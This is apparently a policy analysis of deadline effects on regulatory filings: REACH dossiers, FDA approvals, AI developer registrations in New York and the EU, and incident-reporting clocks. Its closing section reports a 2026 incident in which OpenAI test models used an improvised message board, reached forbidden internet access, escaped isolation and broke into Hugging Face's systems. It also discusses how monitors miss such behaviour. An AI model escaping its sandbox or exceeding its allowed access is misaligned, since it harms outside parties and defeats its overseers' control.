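Companies must by law keep their dossiers up to date. Braunschweiler reported in August 2018 that companies had never updated 67% of all dossiers, although they had updated over half of the lead dossiers. The 67% overstates the neglect, because more than a third of all dossiers belonged to the round that had closed that May, and many were only a few months old. Even if companies had updated none of that round's dossiers, they must also have left about 47% of the older ones without an update since filing. Members have less reason to update, since most of the data are in the lead's dossier.

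### Why these figures do not show that the rush did the damage

None of the REACH results compares early filers with late ones. The 69%, 58% and 74% rates all come from groups that mix early and late dossiers, so even where many firms filed late, a high rate doesn't show that the late dossiers were worse.

Splitting the results by filing date would not by itself show whether rushing lowers quality, because late filers differ from early ones in other ways that affect quality. A firm with a complicated substance needs longer to prepare its dossier and has more opportunities to make mistakes. A small firm may start late because it has no regulatory staff, and file a poor dossier for the same reason. A member of a joint registration may file late only because its lead registrant did.

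The German BfR checked whether companies that registered jointly were registering the same substance, as they must. For substances with one main constituent, 98% of member dossiers were in the right group, compared with only 57% for substances with several. In another 24% of the dossiers for substances with several main constituents, the member was in the wrong group or had not shown that it was in the right one, and the rest were unclear. Both kinds of substance had the same deadlines, so the gap is more likely to come from the difficulty of describing a mixture than from lateness.

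Cost is another likely cause of faults. A company can save the price of an animal study by arguing that it doesn't need one, and it has the same incentive to do so two years before the deadline as two weeks before. The law required ECHA to check only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band, and a company whose argument was rejected could usually supply the data afterwards.

The persistence of faults after the deadline gives this explanation some support. The first German review used dossiers submitted up to March 2014, more than three years after the 2010 deadline, and still found widespread faults. If lack of time had caused most of them, conscientious firms could have fixed them in the months after the deadline. But firms may also have filed in haste and then had no incentive to correct their dossiers, so this evidence does not rule out a rush as the original cause.

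Great Britain's regulator, HSE, has been checking registrations for new substances, which never faced a shared deadline because companies must register them before they start selling, with no transition period. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* shows 13 completed checks, six of which led to a draft decision against the company. Faults clearly occur without a rush. But with 13 cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 75%, so we can't conclude that these dossiers were better than the European ones.

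### Drugs approved just before a deadline

To test whether time pressure itself lowers quality, researchers need a deadline that rushes some decisions but not others. The best-known attempts study deadlines that rush the regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rather than those filing with it.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency committed to deciding 90% of applications on time, and risked losing the fee income if it did not. The limit was six months for priority drugs and twelve months for standard ones. The standard limit was cut to ten months from 1997.

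*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first tested whether the limits changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak appeared before 1992. Among standard drugs, a peak appeared in month 12, then moved to month 10 when the limit did. This is good evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching, because it is hard to think of anything else that would have moved the peak.

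The evidence on safety is weaker. A March 2008 study by Carpenter compared drugs approved close to the deadline with drugs approved at other times. Carpenter corrected the results after the FDA pointed out mistakes, KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Number | Severe safety problem, original | Severe safety problem, corrected |
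|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| At other times | 226 | 3% | 5% |

A drug counted as having a severe problem if it was withdrawn or got a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, which raised the second figure from 3% to 5%. With so few cases, a few disputed classifications can change the percentages substantially.

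The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease treated, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved within two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. A drug that would otherwise have had a 5% chance of a warning would therefore have a chance of about 15%. Drugs approved just before the deadline also drew more safety alerts. Companies discontinued some dosage forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

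Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers who are short of time cut back on the last stage of review, when they decide on the label's warnings and the plan for managing risks. This would explain how haste could cause harm even if the FDA would have approved the same drugs with more time.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding those variables, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had already argued with Carpenter over the 2008 study, so both sides had a position to defend.

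Drugs that the FDA approves in the last two months before its deadline are hard to compare with other drugs, because the timing is not random. A drug with worrying trial data takes longer to review, so it may reach the deadline because it is risky. Statistical controls can remove this problem only if they capture what worried the reviewers.

In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings. They saw no empirical support for the critics' claim that faster reviews had made drugs less safe. But their comparison could easily miss an effect confined to drugs approved at the deadline. By Carpenter's corrected figures, those drugs were 28% of the total and raised the overall rate of severe problems from 5% to about 8%. The law's fees also paid for more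 reviewers, which could have improved the other decisions.

### The December surge

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines deadlines that exist only by custom. It found that regulators approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in a sample from Europe and Asia, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before local holidays. They spiked before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in China, Japan and South Korea. No formal target falls on those dates, so Cohen and colleagues think that officials were trying to finish pending work.

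Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The estimate was fairly precise for Europe but only borderline significant for the United States. December drugs had even more reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month, with about 10% more reports for each additional nine percentage points in the share.

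Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, and the effect remained in the US data after adjusting for market size. Market size matters because a drug with more users gets more reports, even if it is no less safe.

They also tested whether companies timed risky applications so that decisions would fall in a busy December. For US drugs approved after 1998, they calculated when each decision would have been due under the FDA's time limits. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others, which counts against deliberate timing.

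But it also raises a doubt about the main finding. A drug's due date depends on when the company applied, so it should have little to do with how hard the review was. If a December rush made reviews worse, drugs due in December should have fared at least slightly worse too. Perhaps they didn't because the FDA approved many of them in other months, which would dilute the effect. Or perhaps the drugs officials pushed through in December differed from the rest in some way the data don't show.

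Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December approvals may have led to 1,400 to 9,000 extra deaths a year. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 reports per drug, treating a fifth of those reports as excess, and counting the 7.6% that involve a death. This assumes that the drug caused all of those deaths and that a slower review would have prevented them. The study also could not measure the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner.

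### Hurried regulators and hurried filers

These results do not apply directly to companies filing registrations. A drug reviewer cannot choose when an application arrives, and a reviewer in a hurry can look less closely. A REACH registrant had years to start, unless it was waiting for a lead registrant. It could not speed up a laboratory test much, but it could omit the test and write a justification instead. Companies with plenty of time did that too, so a reader of the dossier often cannot tell whether a company skipped a test to save time or to save money.

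Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar surges in patent approvals and in spending by US federal agencies. In those cases too, the people in a hurry are officials, either patent examiners or agency buyers. A surge alone also doesn't show that the decisions were bad. Researchers have to measure the quality of the decisions separately, as the drug studies tried to do.

Company annual reports offer a closer test, because the filer is the one in a hurry. Brooks and colleagues found that the proportion of larger companies filing late did not rise when the SEC shortened their deadline. But a company could have met the earlier date by checking its figures less carefully. A proper test would compare later corrections to accounts between companies whose deadline changed and companies whose deadline stayed the same.

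In REACH, the dossiers of 562 firms had gaps because the firms ran out of time to get test data, and they were given extra time in 2018 to supply it. That count is a minimum, since other firms in the same position may have covered the gap with a justification, without reporting that they had run out of time. The known gaps were also unusually harmless, because ECHA knew what was missing and had set a date for it.

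ECHA could learn much more from its own records, which include the date of every dossier and the result of every compliance check. It could take the dossiers it selected at random, keep only those from lead registrants in the same tonnage band, and compare failure rates by filing date. If dossiers filed in the last fortnight failed no more often than those filed in the spring, it would be hard to argue that haste has a large effect. If they failed more often, ECHA would still have to allow for the difficulty of the substance. It could do that at least partly, because each dossier shows whether the substance is a mixture and how many tests the company replaced with an argument.

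### Form and substance

A regulator can expect late filings to be nearly as complete as early ones if filers can run its checks themselves before submitting, as ECHA's late filers could. The trial registry in 2005 also supports this, since vague drug names became rarer during the rush, after journal editors had warned that they would reject them. The main risk with formal requirements is that a firm filing on the last day has no time to fix a rejected submission. ECHA's system rejected one in five submissions in the final two months before the 2010 deadline.

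Filings are likely to have many faults, rushed or not, where the law lets filers argue their way out of a requirement and few of them expect an expert to read the argument. How much rushing adds to these faults is unknown. The drug studies concern regulators, and their findings range from no reliable effect to a tripling of the odds of a serious warning. For filers, the safest prediction is that rushing will leave gaps where an item takes a fixed time to obtain, such as a long animal study or an outside audit. Rushing should do little damage to a form that lists a company's address, owners and contact persons, such as the Illinois disclosure statement.

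## When AI developers are likely to register

New York will probably receive between five and ten registrations by 1 January 2027, most of them in the second half of December. No registration appears to be public yet, so this forecast is based on counts of the companies that train very large models and on how they behaved before earlier deadlines.

### Who will file in New York

Bot Mutiny points out that the state's announcement of the portal doesn't name any covered companies, so outsiders have to work out the list themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are almost certainly on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) singles out these five for publishing or updating fuller safety frameworks, which describe how a developer tests its models for severe risks and what it does about them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by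 Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, also covers five top developers.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, which suggests an upper limit of ten developers, though the projection may have been too low. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily pass the revenue test, but it is unclear whether each has trained a model above the threshold. Alibaba Cloud, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed alongside the five, would also have to register if it operated such a model in New York.

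The law leaves it partly unclear who must register. According to Davis Polk, the 10^26 operations include computing used to fine-tune an existing model. If the state's new AI office, DIGIT, read this very broadly and counted a model's original training towards the total of any company that fine-tunes it, many large software firms would have to register. A smaller problem is that the revenue test uses the "preceding calendar year", which on 1 January 2027 is 2026. A developer with revenue near $500 million may not know whether it is covered until its accountants close the books some weeks later.

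According to the text on Public.Law, DIGIT's duty to publish a list of filers takes effect on 1 January, along with the rest of the section. The law does not require the list to show filing dates. If DIGIT leaves them out, people outside the office will be able to measure a last-minute rush only by saving copies of the list as it grows.

### Why they would wait, and what it would cost the office

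The earlier delay formula is almost no help here because the sums are so small. If the statement takes $20,000 of lawyers' time, waiting a month saves about $480 at the 2% monthly chance of relief used before, and filing a day late costs up to $1,000. Neither amount matters to a company with revenue above $500 million, so the filing date will probably depend on office habits.

Developers also have practical reasons to file in December. Filing early makes the two-yearly renewal due sooner. A private company in the middle of a funding round might wait until the round closes, since a change in its list of 5% owners could require a new filing.

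The duty to register might also disappear, because President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But a company gains little by delaying a short form in the hope of a court ruling.

If ten short forms arrived on 31 December, one clerk could probably check them for blank fields in a day. Reviewing the safety frameworks would be more work, and DIGIT is very new. Spangler reports that Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September, 50 days before the portal opened. The attorney general's enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes.

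*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, giving quotations and reasons for each of its 780 judgements. DIGIT would need to make 650 judgements to review ten frameworks the same way. At 15 minutes each, a guess that may be optimistic, the work would take one person about 160 hours, or four weeks. Five frameworks would take two weeks.

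A cluster of frameworks could keep a small office busy for much of January if DIGIT waited until then to read them. Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites, and California has required large developers to do so since January 2026, so DIGIT could start reading in the autumn and leave only the New York changes for the new year. According to Chip Dispatch, a new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital funding, will also help DIGIT review the frameworks.

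A rush is more likely to recur with the risk summaries that large developers must send New York. Davis Polk explains that these summaries cover any risk assessments of the developers' internal model use and are due every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to a different schedule. If every developer counts from 1 January, the first summaries will all be due around the end of March 2027, and the same firms will file together every quarter after that. DIGIT can prevent this by agreeing to staggered dates.

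### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU database will have far more filers, and many of them will be small. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists hiring, credit scoring and exam scoring as high-risk uses, and many ordinary software companies sell tools for them.

No official forecast of the number of filers appears to exist, so any figure is a guess. If each of the 27 member states had 40 providers with a system to register, there would be 1,080 filers, and with 400 each there would be 10,800. For comparison, 3,215 companies registered chemicals in the 2013 REACH round and 5,435 in 2018. Even the low guess is more than a hundred times the likely number of filers in New York.

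These providers resemble the later REACH registrants and the German companies under NIS2. Many will have no compliance department, and each must work out for itself whether the law covers its product. If they all had to register existing products by 2 December 2027, a last-minute rush and many late registrations would be likely.

But most existing products are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so companies have more reason to launch before that date than to register by it.

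How strongly this encourages an early launch depends on how long a design lasts. Suppose full compliance costs €200,000, and launching three months ahead of plan costs €50,000 in overtime and lost testing.

- If the company never changes the design significantly, it avoids the €200,000 altogether and gains €150,000 by hurrying.
- If it expects a significant redesign after two years, it only postpones the €200,000. At the interest rate used earlier that is worth about €18,000, so hurrying loses money.

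The incentive is therefore strong for stable products and weak for those that change constantly, as much AI software does. A company might also delay improving a product to keep the exemption, or argue that a large change was not significant, and neither would appear in a register.

If many companies do hurry, the register will have surprisingly few entries at first. Companies will have moved launches planned for early 2028 to autumn 2027, when they didn't have to register them, and registrations will pick up only as companies redesign old products or release new ones. Officials could easily mistake the low numbers for widespread evasion. To distinguish evasion from early launches, they would need launch dates from product announcements or sales records. An unusual number of launches before December 2027, with a shortfall afterwards, would resemble the pattern Dharmapala found around the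 $75 million threshold, with a date in place of a dollar amount.

### The public-sector deadline of 2030

For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, 32 months after the rules begin for Annex III uses. An early launch therefore helps a company that sells to job centres or police forces only until that date. Like chemical makers in 2010, the company then faces a fixed deadline for products already on the market.

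Under REACH, members of a joint registration had to wait for their lead registrant to file. Public authorities may face a similar delay, because they register their use of an AI system by selecting it in the database, which they can't do until the supplier has registered it. If a supplier files in the last week of July, hundreds of authorities could have only a few days to make their entries, during the summer holidays.

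AI suppliers are more likely to file late than chemical companies were under REACH, for two reasons. The EU has no equivalent of pre-registration for AI, so regulators will not have a list of expected filers to remind. Also, a supplier may reasonably doubt that anyone would order a hospital or police force to switch off a working system on 3 August. However, the customer has its own legal duty and can press the supplier to file, as buyers of industrial chemicals did to some extent.

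### General-purpose models released before August 2025

Providers of general-purpose models had a similar reason to launch before 2 August 2025, because doing so gave them two extra years to bring the model into compliance.

The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) reported that the Commission's AI Office planned to work closely with providers until then to help them comply. An early release therefore gives a developer only one extra year without fines, from August 2026 to August 2027, rather than two. A leading developer will usually have replaced its best model by then, so the extra year protects a product that few customers still want.

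There appears to be no evidence that releases clustered before the cut-off, and no study that tested for it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. A company that cared much about the extra time would presumably have tried to launch before then, though a single case can't establish whether releases clustered.

August 2027 is a calendar deadline for any older models that remain, but it seems unlikely to cause a noticeable rush. Developers will often find it cheaper to stop selling a two-year-old model in the EU than to document it, as some REACH registrants found with marginal chemicals. The exceptions will be older models that customers have built into products and cannot easily replace. Withdrawing a model with freely downloadable weights is also difficult, because the developer can stop offering it but cannot recall existing copies.

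### The promise made in Seoul

AI developers have already faced one shared deadline for publishing safety documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Four more companies signed later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such frameworks.

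| Company | First framework | Compared with 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | About 17 months before |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | About 14 months before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | About 9 months before |
| Magic | July 2024 | About 7 months before |
| Meta | Week of 3 February 2025 | Up to 7 days before |
| G42 | About 6 February 2025 | About 4 days before |
| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | About 1 day before |
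| Cohere | February 2025 | Day uncertain |
| xAI (draft) | Dated 20 February 2025 | 10 days after |
| Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | By March 2025 | Uncertain |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None by December 2025 | At least 9 months late |

The dates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic come from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and Meta's comes from the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025). The dates for G42, Amazon, Cohere and xAI are less certain because they come from the names and web addresses of files METR links to. Amazon's file name contains "2-7" and "final 2-9", which look like dates, and the address of G42's file contains a number that looks like an upload time on 6 February. An earlier version of xAI's draft may also have been online before the date on the linked copy.

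Going by these dates, at least three of the twelve companies (25%) published their frameworks in the final 14 days. If Cohere, xAI and the three undated companies also did, the total is eight (67%). A better comparison leaves out the four companies that had published by July 2024, because they had little left to do. Of the other eight, at least three (38%) and possibly all published in the final 14 days, which made up about 5% of the roughly 265 days available.

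Some of the early companies also published that week. Google DeepMind released a second version of its framework just before the summit, and OpenAI's progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), is dated 7 February. On the same day, the British government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page to add organisations that had signed since Seoul.

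The deadline also seems to have been the main reason the later companies published at all. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025. In November, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still gave the number as "at least 12" and noted that it had more than doubled during the year, so almost all of that growth had happened by March. Publication of frameworks nearly stopped after the deadline, whereas registrations under REACH and NIS2 continued after theirs.

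According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty signatories had published no framework for severe risks by March, and METR still listed the same six in December. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count as frameworks. All five of the near-certain New York filers had published something. Companies faced no fine for breaking the promise, so this is closer to a test of reputation alone than of a legal deadline. It suggests that large American developers will respond to a deadline even without a penalty, but that some others will not.

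Publishing on time was also easier than keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, judged that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, which published on time, had not kept all of it. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic, the first company to publish, came top with 34%, and Cohere, which published in the month of the deadline, came last with 8%. This compares only two companies, and Anthropic had had longer to revise its framework, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of haste.

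### The dates that carried legal force

The next date was 2 August 2025, when the EU duties for general-purpose models began. The voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, came out 23 days earlier, on 10 July. There appears to be no official dated list of signatures, so the share that came in the last 14 days is unknown. That share would be weak evidence of last-minute signing anyway, because about 60% of signatures would have fallen in those 14 days if companies had signed at an even rate from 10 July.

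The Commission also left little time to read its guidelines on who must comply, which it published on 18 July, 15 days before the duties began. A company that wanted to read them before committing itself had to wait until the last two weeks to decide.

Frameworks show no cluster around that date. The Future of Life Institute lists the versions that five developers had in force in late 2025:

- OpenAI's dates from 15 April, 109 days before the EU duties began.
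- Anthropic's dates from 14 May, 80 days before.
- Meta's dates from 14 July, 19 days before.
- xAI's dates from 20 August, 18 days after.
- Google DeepMind's dates from 22 September, 51 days after.

None of the five falls in the final two weeks. The list shows only the latest version of each, so it could miss an update that a company later replaced. Still, the lack of a cluster makes sense because the Commission could not impose fines for another year, and developers may have paid more attention to that later date. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute observed that the same five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but it does not give enough dates to measure how many did so at the last minute.

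California's SB 53 is a better guide to New York, since both laws require large developers to publish a framework and both took effect on 1 January. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, 94 days before it took effect. Anthropic announced its California framework on 19 December, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). By then 81 of the 94 days (86%) had passed, leaving 13.

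Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major developer had yet set out how it would comply. Any that published a plan before the law took effect must therefore have done so in the last 13 days. Some may have published nothing new because they thought their existing framework was good enough.

One would expect Anthropic to be early, because it supported the law, had published its first framework in 2023 and had no reason to hope for a delay. It still finished with less than two weeks to go, so the others seem unlikely to be much faster. The same interval before New York's deadline gives Saturday, 19 December 2026. The New York statement is much shorter than a framework, so a lawyer could file it in November, but a short form is also easy to leave until the end of the year.

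### What the 2026 postponement taught companies

EU legislators postponed the main Annex III requirements by 16 months only weeks before they were due to apply. A provider that wanted to be ready on time had to do most of the work before it knew whether the deadline would change.

How much a provider gained by waiting depends on when it launches. Suppose compliance costs €100,000. A company that launches in 2028 still has to spend the money, but 16 months later than under the old timetable, which saves about €6,200 in interest. A company that launched in October 2026 saves much more, because the old timetable required it to comply before its first sale, while the new one exempts it until it significantly changes the design. If it had prepared on schedule, it would have spent the €100,000 without any legal need, although the testing might have improved the product.

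A company deciding now whether to prepare for December 2027 needs to estimate the chance of another postponement. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate by adding one to the number of past postponements and two to the number of past deadlines, then dividing the first sum by the second. The EU postponed none of its three REACH deadlines, so the estimate is (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. Including the 2026 postponement raises it to (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 33%.

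That raises the monthly chance of relief from 1.8% to 3.3% when spread over the twelve months to December 2027. In the earlier illustration, a company would then wait until another month's delay added about €3,700 to its expected loss from being late, up from €2,200. The postponement should make companies start later, but not enormously later.

This calculation assumes that a postponement cancels the cost, which is roughly true only for a company whose product will be on sale before the new date. It also assumes that deadlines for chemicals and AI are equally easy to move. Legislators might be more willing to delay an AI law because the technology changes quickly and industry opposition is strong.

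There is also a good argument against expecting a second postponement. If the technical standards and national authorities are ready by mid-2027, legislators will no longer have the reason they gave for the first. A single postponement is also more like the occasional tax extensions in Pakistan, after which companies went back to filing on time, than like UK REACH, where three postponements have given firms much better reason to expect a fourth.

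A second postponement would mainly extend the period in which companies can bring new products to market without registering them. Most providers of existing systems would be exempt with or without it. For companies that sell to public authorities, the 2030 date matters more, and the July amendment did not change it.

### Forecasts

The probabilities below are judgements, not results of a model. The forecasts about EU registrations assume that legislators keep the dates they refer to.

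| Forecast | When to check | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| New York's public list names between five and ten developers | 28 February 2027 | 75% |
| At least half of the developers that register in New York by the deadline do so on or after 18 December 2026 | When filing dates become known | 75% |
| The EU postpones the Annex III requirements again | 2 December 2027 | 25% |
| Providers register more high-risk systems in the second half of 2028 than in the first | 1 January 2029 | 70% |
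| Of the older public-sector systems that providers register on time, at least 40% arrive in the last eight weeks before 2 August 2030 | End of 2030 | 65% |
| Late registrations of those systems add at least a fifth to the on-time total within a year | 2 August 2031 | 60% |

If registrations in New York arrived evenly over the 52 days, only 27% would fall in the final two weeks, so a share of half or more would be a real but small case of deadline bunching. With so few filers, two early companies could change the result. The forecast also relies heavily on what Anthropic did before SB 53. If most developers register in November, the most likely explanation is that they had no reason to wait because the form was short, and that the late publication of long frameworks was a poor guide to when they would file a short form.

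## Incident reports and clocks that start with an event

A clock that starts with an event doesn't produce a wave of reports, even if every firm uses all the time it has. Suppose AI developers have 120 reportable incidents a year in New York, about one every three days, at unrelated times. The state will get a report about every three days whether developers all file immediately or all wait until the end of their 72 hours, though if they wait, each report will arrive three days later.

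Reports would bunch up if the incidents did. A flaw in software that ten developers share could cause ten incidents in one day. If every developer waited the full 72 hours to report, all ten reports would arrive three days later. The reports would be more spread out if the developers took different lengths of time.

Reports can also bunch because people discover old incidents at about the same time. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its models on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July. In September, outside researchers exposed two more OpenAI incidents within a week of each other, both from May. The first disclosure may have prompted other people to look. But four disclosures are too few to establish this, and similar models may instead have begun to cause similar trouble at about the same time.

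To see whether firms report at the last minute, a regulator has to count the days from the start of each firm's clock to its report. A chart of reports by calendar date would not show this.

### Late reports about medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 of these reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

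| Time from learning of the event to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The late reports add up to 600,497, or 13.5% of the total. The publisher, BMJ Group, opened its press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, by saying that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That figure is 29% of the total and the source of the claim that nearly 30% were late, but it counts every undated report as late. Some of them probably were, so the true share is between 13.5% and 29%. Among the reports with valid dates, 16% were late.

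Two thirds of the late reports missed the deadline by more than five months. If manufacturers had merely run out of time, we would expect most late reports to arrive in the first few weeks after day 30. Such long delays suggest that manufacturers had a backlog, didn't recognise that the event was reportable, or chose to hold the report back, but the researchers could not determine which.

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers and 13 of the 88,448 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical manufacturer reports. There are only about ten large AI developers, so one company's habits could determine the share of reports that are late across the industry.

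Manufacturers were less often late in reporting deaths than other events. By the release's figures, 7.4% of death reports were late, compared with 12.8% of injury reports and 14.0% of malfunction reports. These percentages include undated reports in the totals, so the comparison could be skewed if dates were missing more often for one kind of event. But reports on high-risk devices were late more often than those on low-risk devices, at 22.4% of dated reports compared with 6.9%.

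None of this shows whether manufacturers file at the last minute, because the 71% includes reports filed on any day from day 1 to day 30. A spike on days 28 to 30 would be the equivalent of a REACH rush. The lead researcher posted the files needed to rebuild the study's figures in Everhart (2025), *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"*, so anyone could check for such a spike.

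The study also relies on manufacturers to report when they learned of an event. A manufacturer that learned of one on 1 March but enters 20 March gains 19 days, and its report may then count as on time. The 71% figure could therefore be too high even for the reports with valid dates.

### How a firm can start its clock late

An AI developer can take a week to report an incident under a 72-hour rule without being late. Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert at 9 a.m. on Monday. An engineer investigates on Tuesday and Wednesday, a manager passes the findings to the lawyers on Thursday, and at 9 a.m. on Friday the lawyers conclude that there are grounds to believe a reportable incident has occurred. The 72 hours start then and end at 9 a.m. the next Monday.

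| Step | What can delay it |
|---|---|
| Detecting the event | The firm does not monitor for this kind of behaviour, or has too many false alarms to check |
| Deciding that it qualifies | Staff who saw the warning do not tell the people who decide, or lawyers read the definition narrowly |
| Sending the first report | The firm uses all its time to gather detail and obtain approvals |
| Sending updates | The firm waits until its investigators are certain |
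| Sending the final report | The firm decides that the incident is not over yet |

Only the third step falls within the 72 hours. The first two come before the clock starts, and a firm has the most influence over them.

Even a firm that is trying to detect incidents can be slow to do so. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that a warning sign is little use as an alarm if it turns up across millions of test runs. Suppose 20 of a developer's ten million runs are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 10,000 alerts, of which 18 will be real. Staff would have to check about 560 alerts for each real one.

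A law could hardly start the clock at the first alert, because firms would have to report thousands of false alarms or would stop using sensitive monitors. Starting it at the event would remove most of the firm's influence over the deadline, but a firm that discovered a three-month-old incident would already be late and would have a reason to keep quiet.

Legislators have therefore mostly started the clock when the firm becomes aware of an incident, or has good reason to believe one occurred. This gives a careless firm more time than a careful one, because a firm that does not look for incidents has none to report. Evidence can also disappear before the firm learns of an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants providers to track relevant information before anything goes wrong, since much of it may otherwise be lost or overwritten.

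### OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, but nobody had told the models to attack an outside company. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
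|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent (a model working on its own) use an improvised message board, and sees forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
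| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

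Shortly before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, an EU official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to a wire report carried by Euronext. If so, OpenAI informed the Commission within about a day, counting from 20 July. This may have been an informal notice, with the formal report following later.

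OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether the notice was on time depends on which of the warnings started the five-day period.

| If the clock started on | Five days would have ended on | A notice on 21 July would have been |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (the team's observation) | 31 May | 51 days late |
| 27 June (first alert) | 2 July | 19 days late |
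| 5 July (second alert) | 10 July | 11 days late |
| 19 July (third alert) | 24 July | On time |
| 20 July (connection to Hugging Face) | 25 July | On time |

The first three rows are a stretch legally, because nobody had yet broken into Hugging Face, and a breach of a firm's own test systems may not be serious enough to report. But they show how much the choice of starting date matters, since the possible dates span eight weeks and the time limit is five days.

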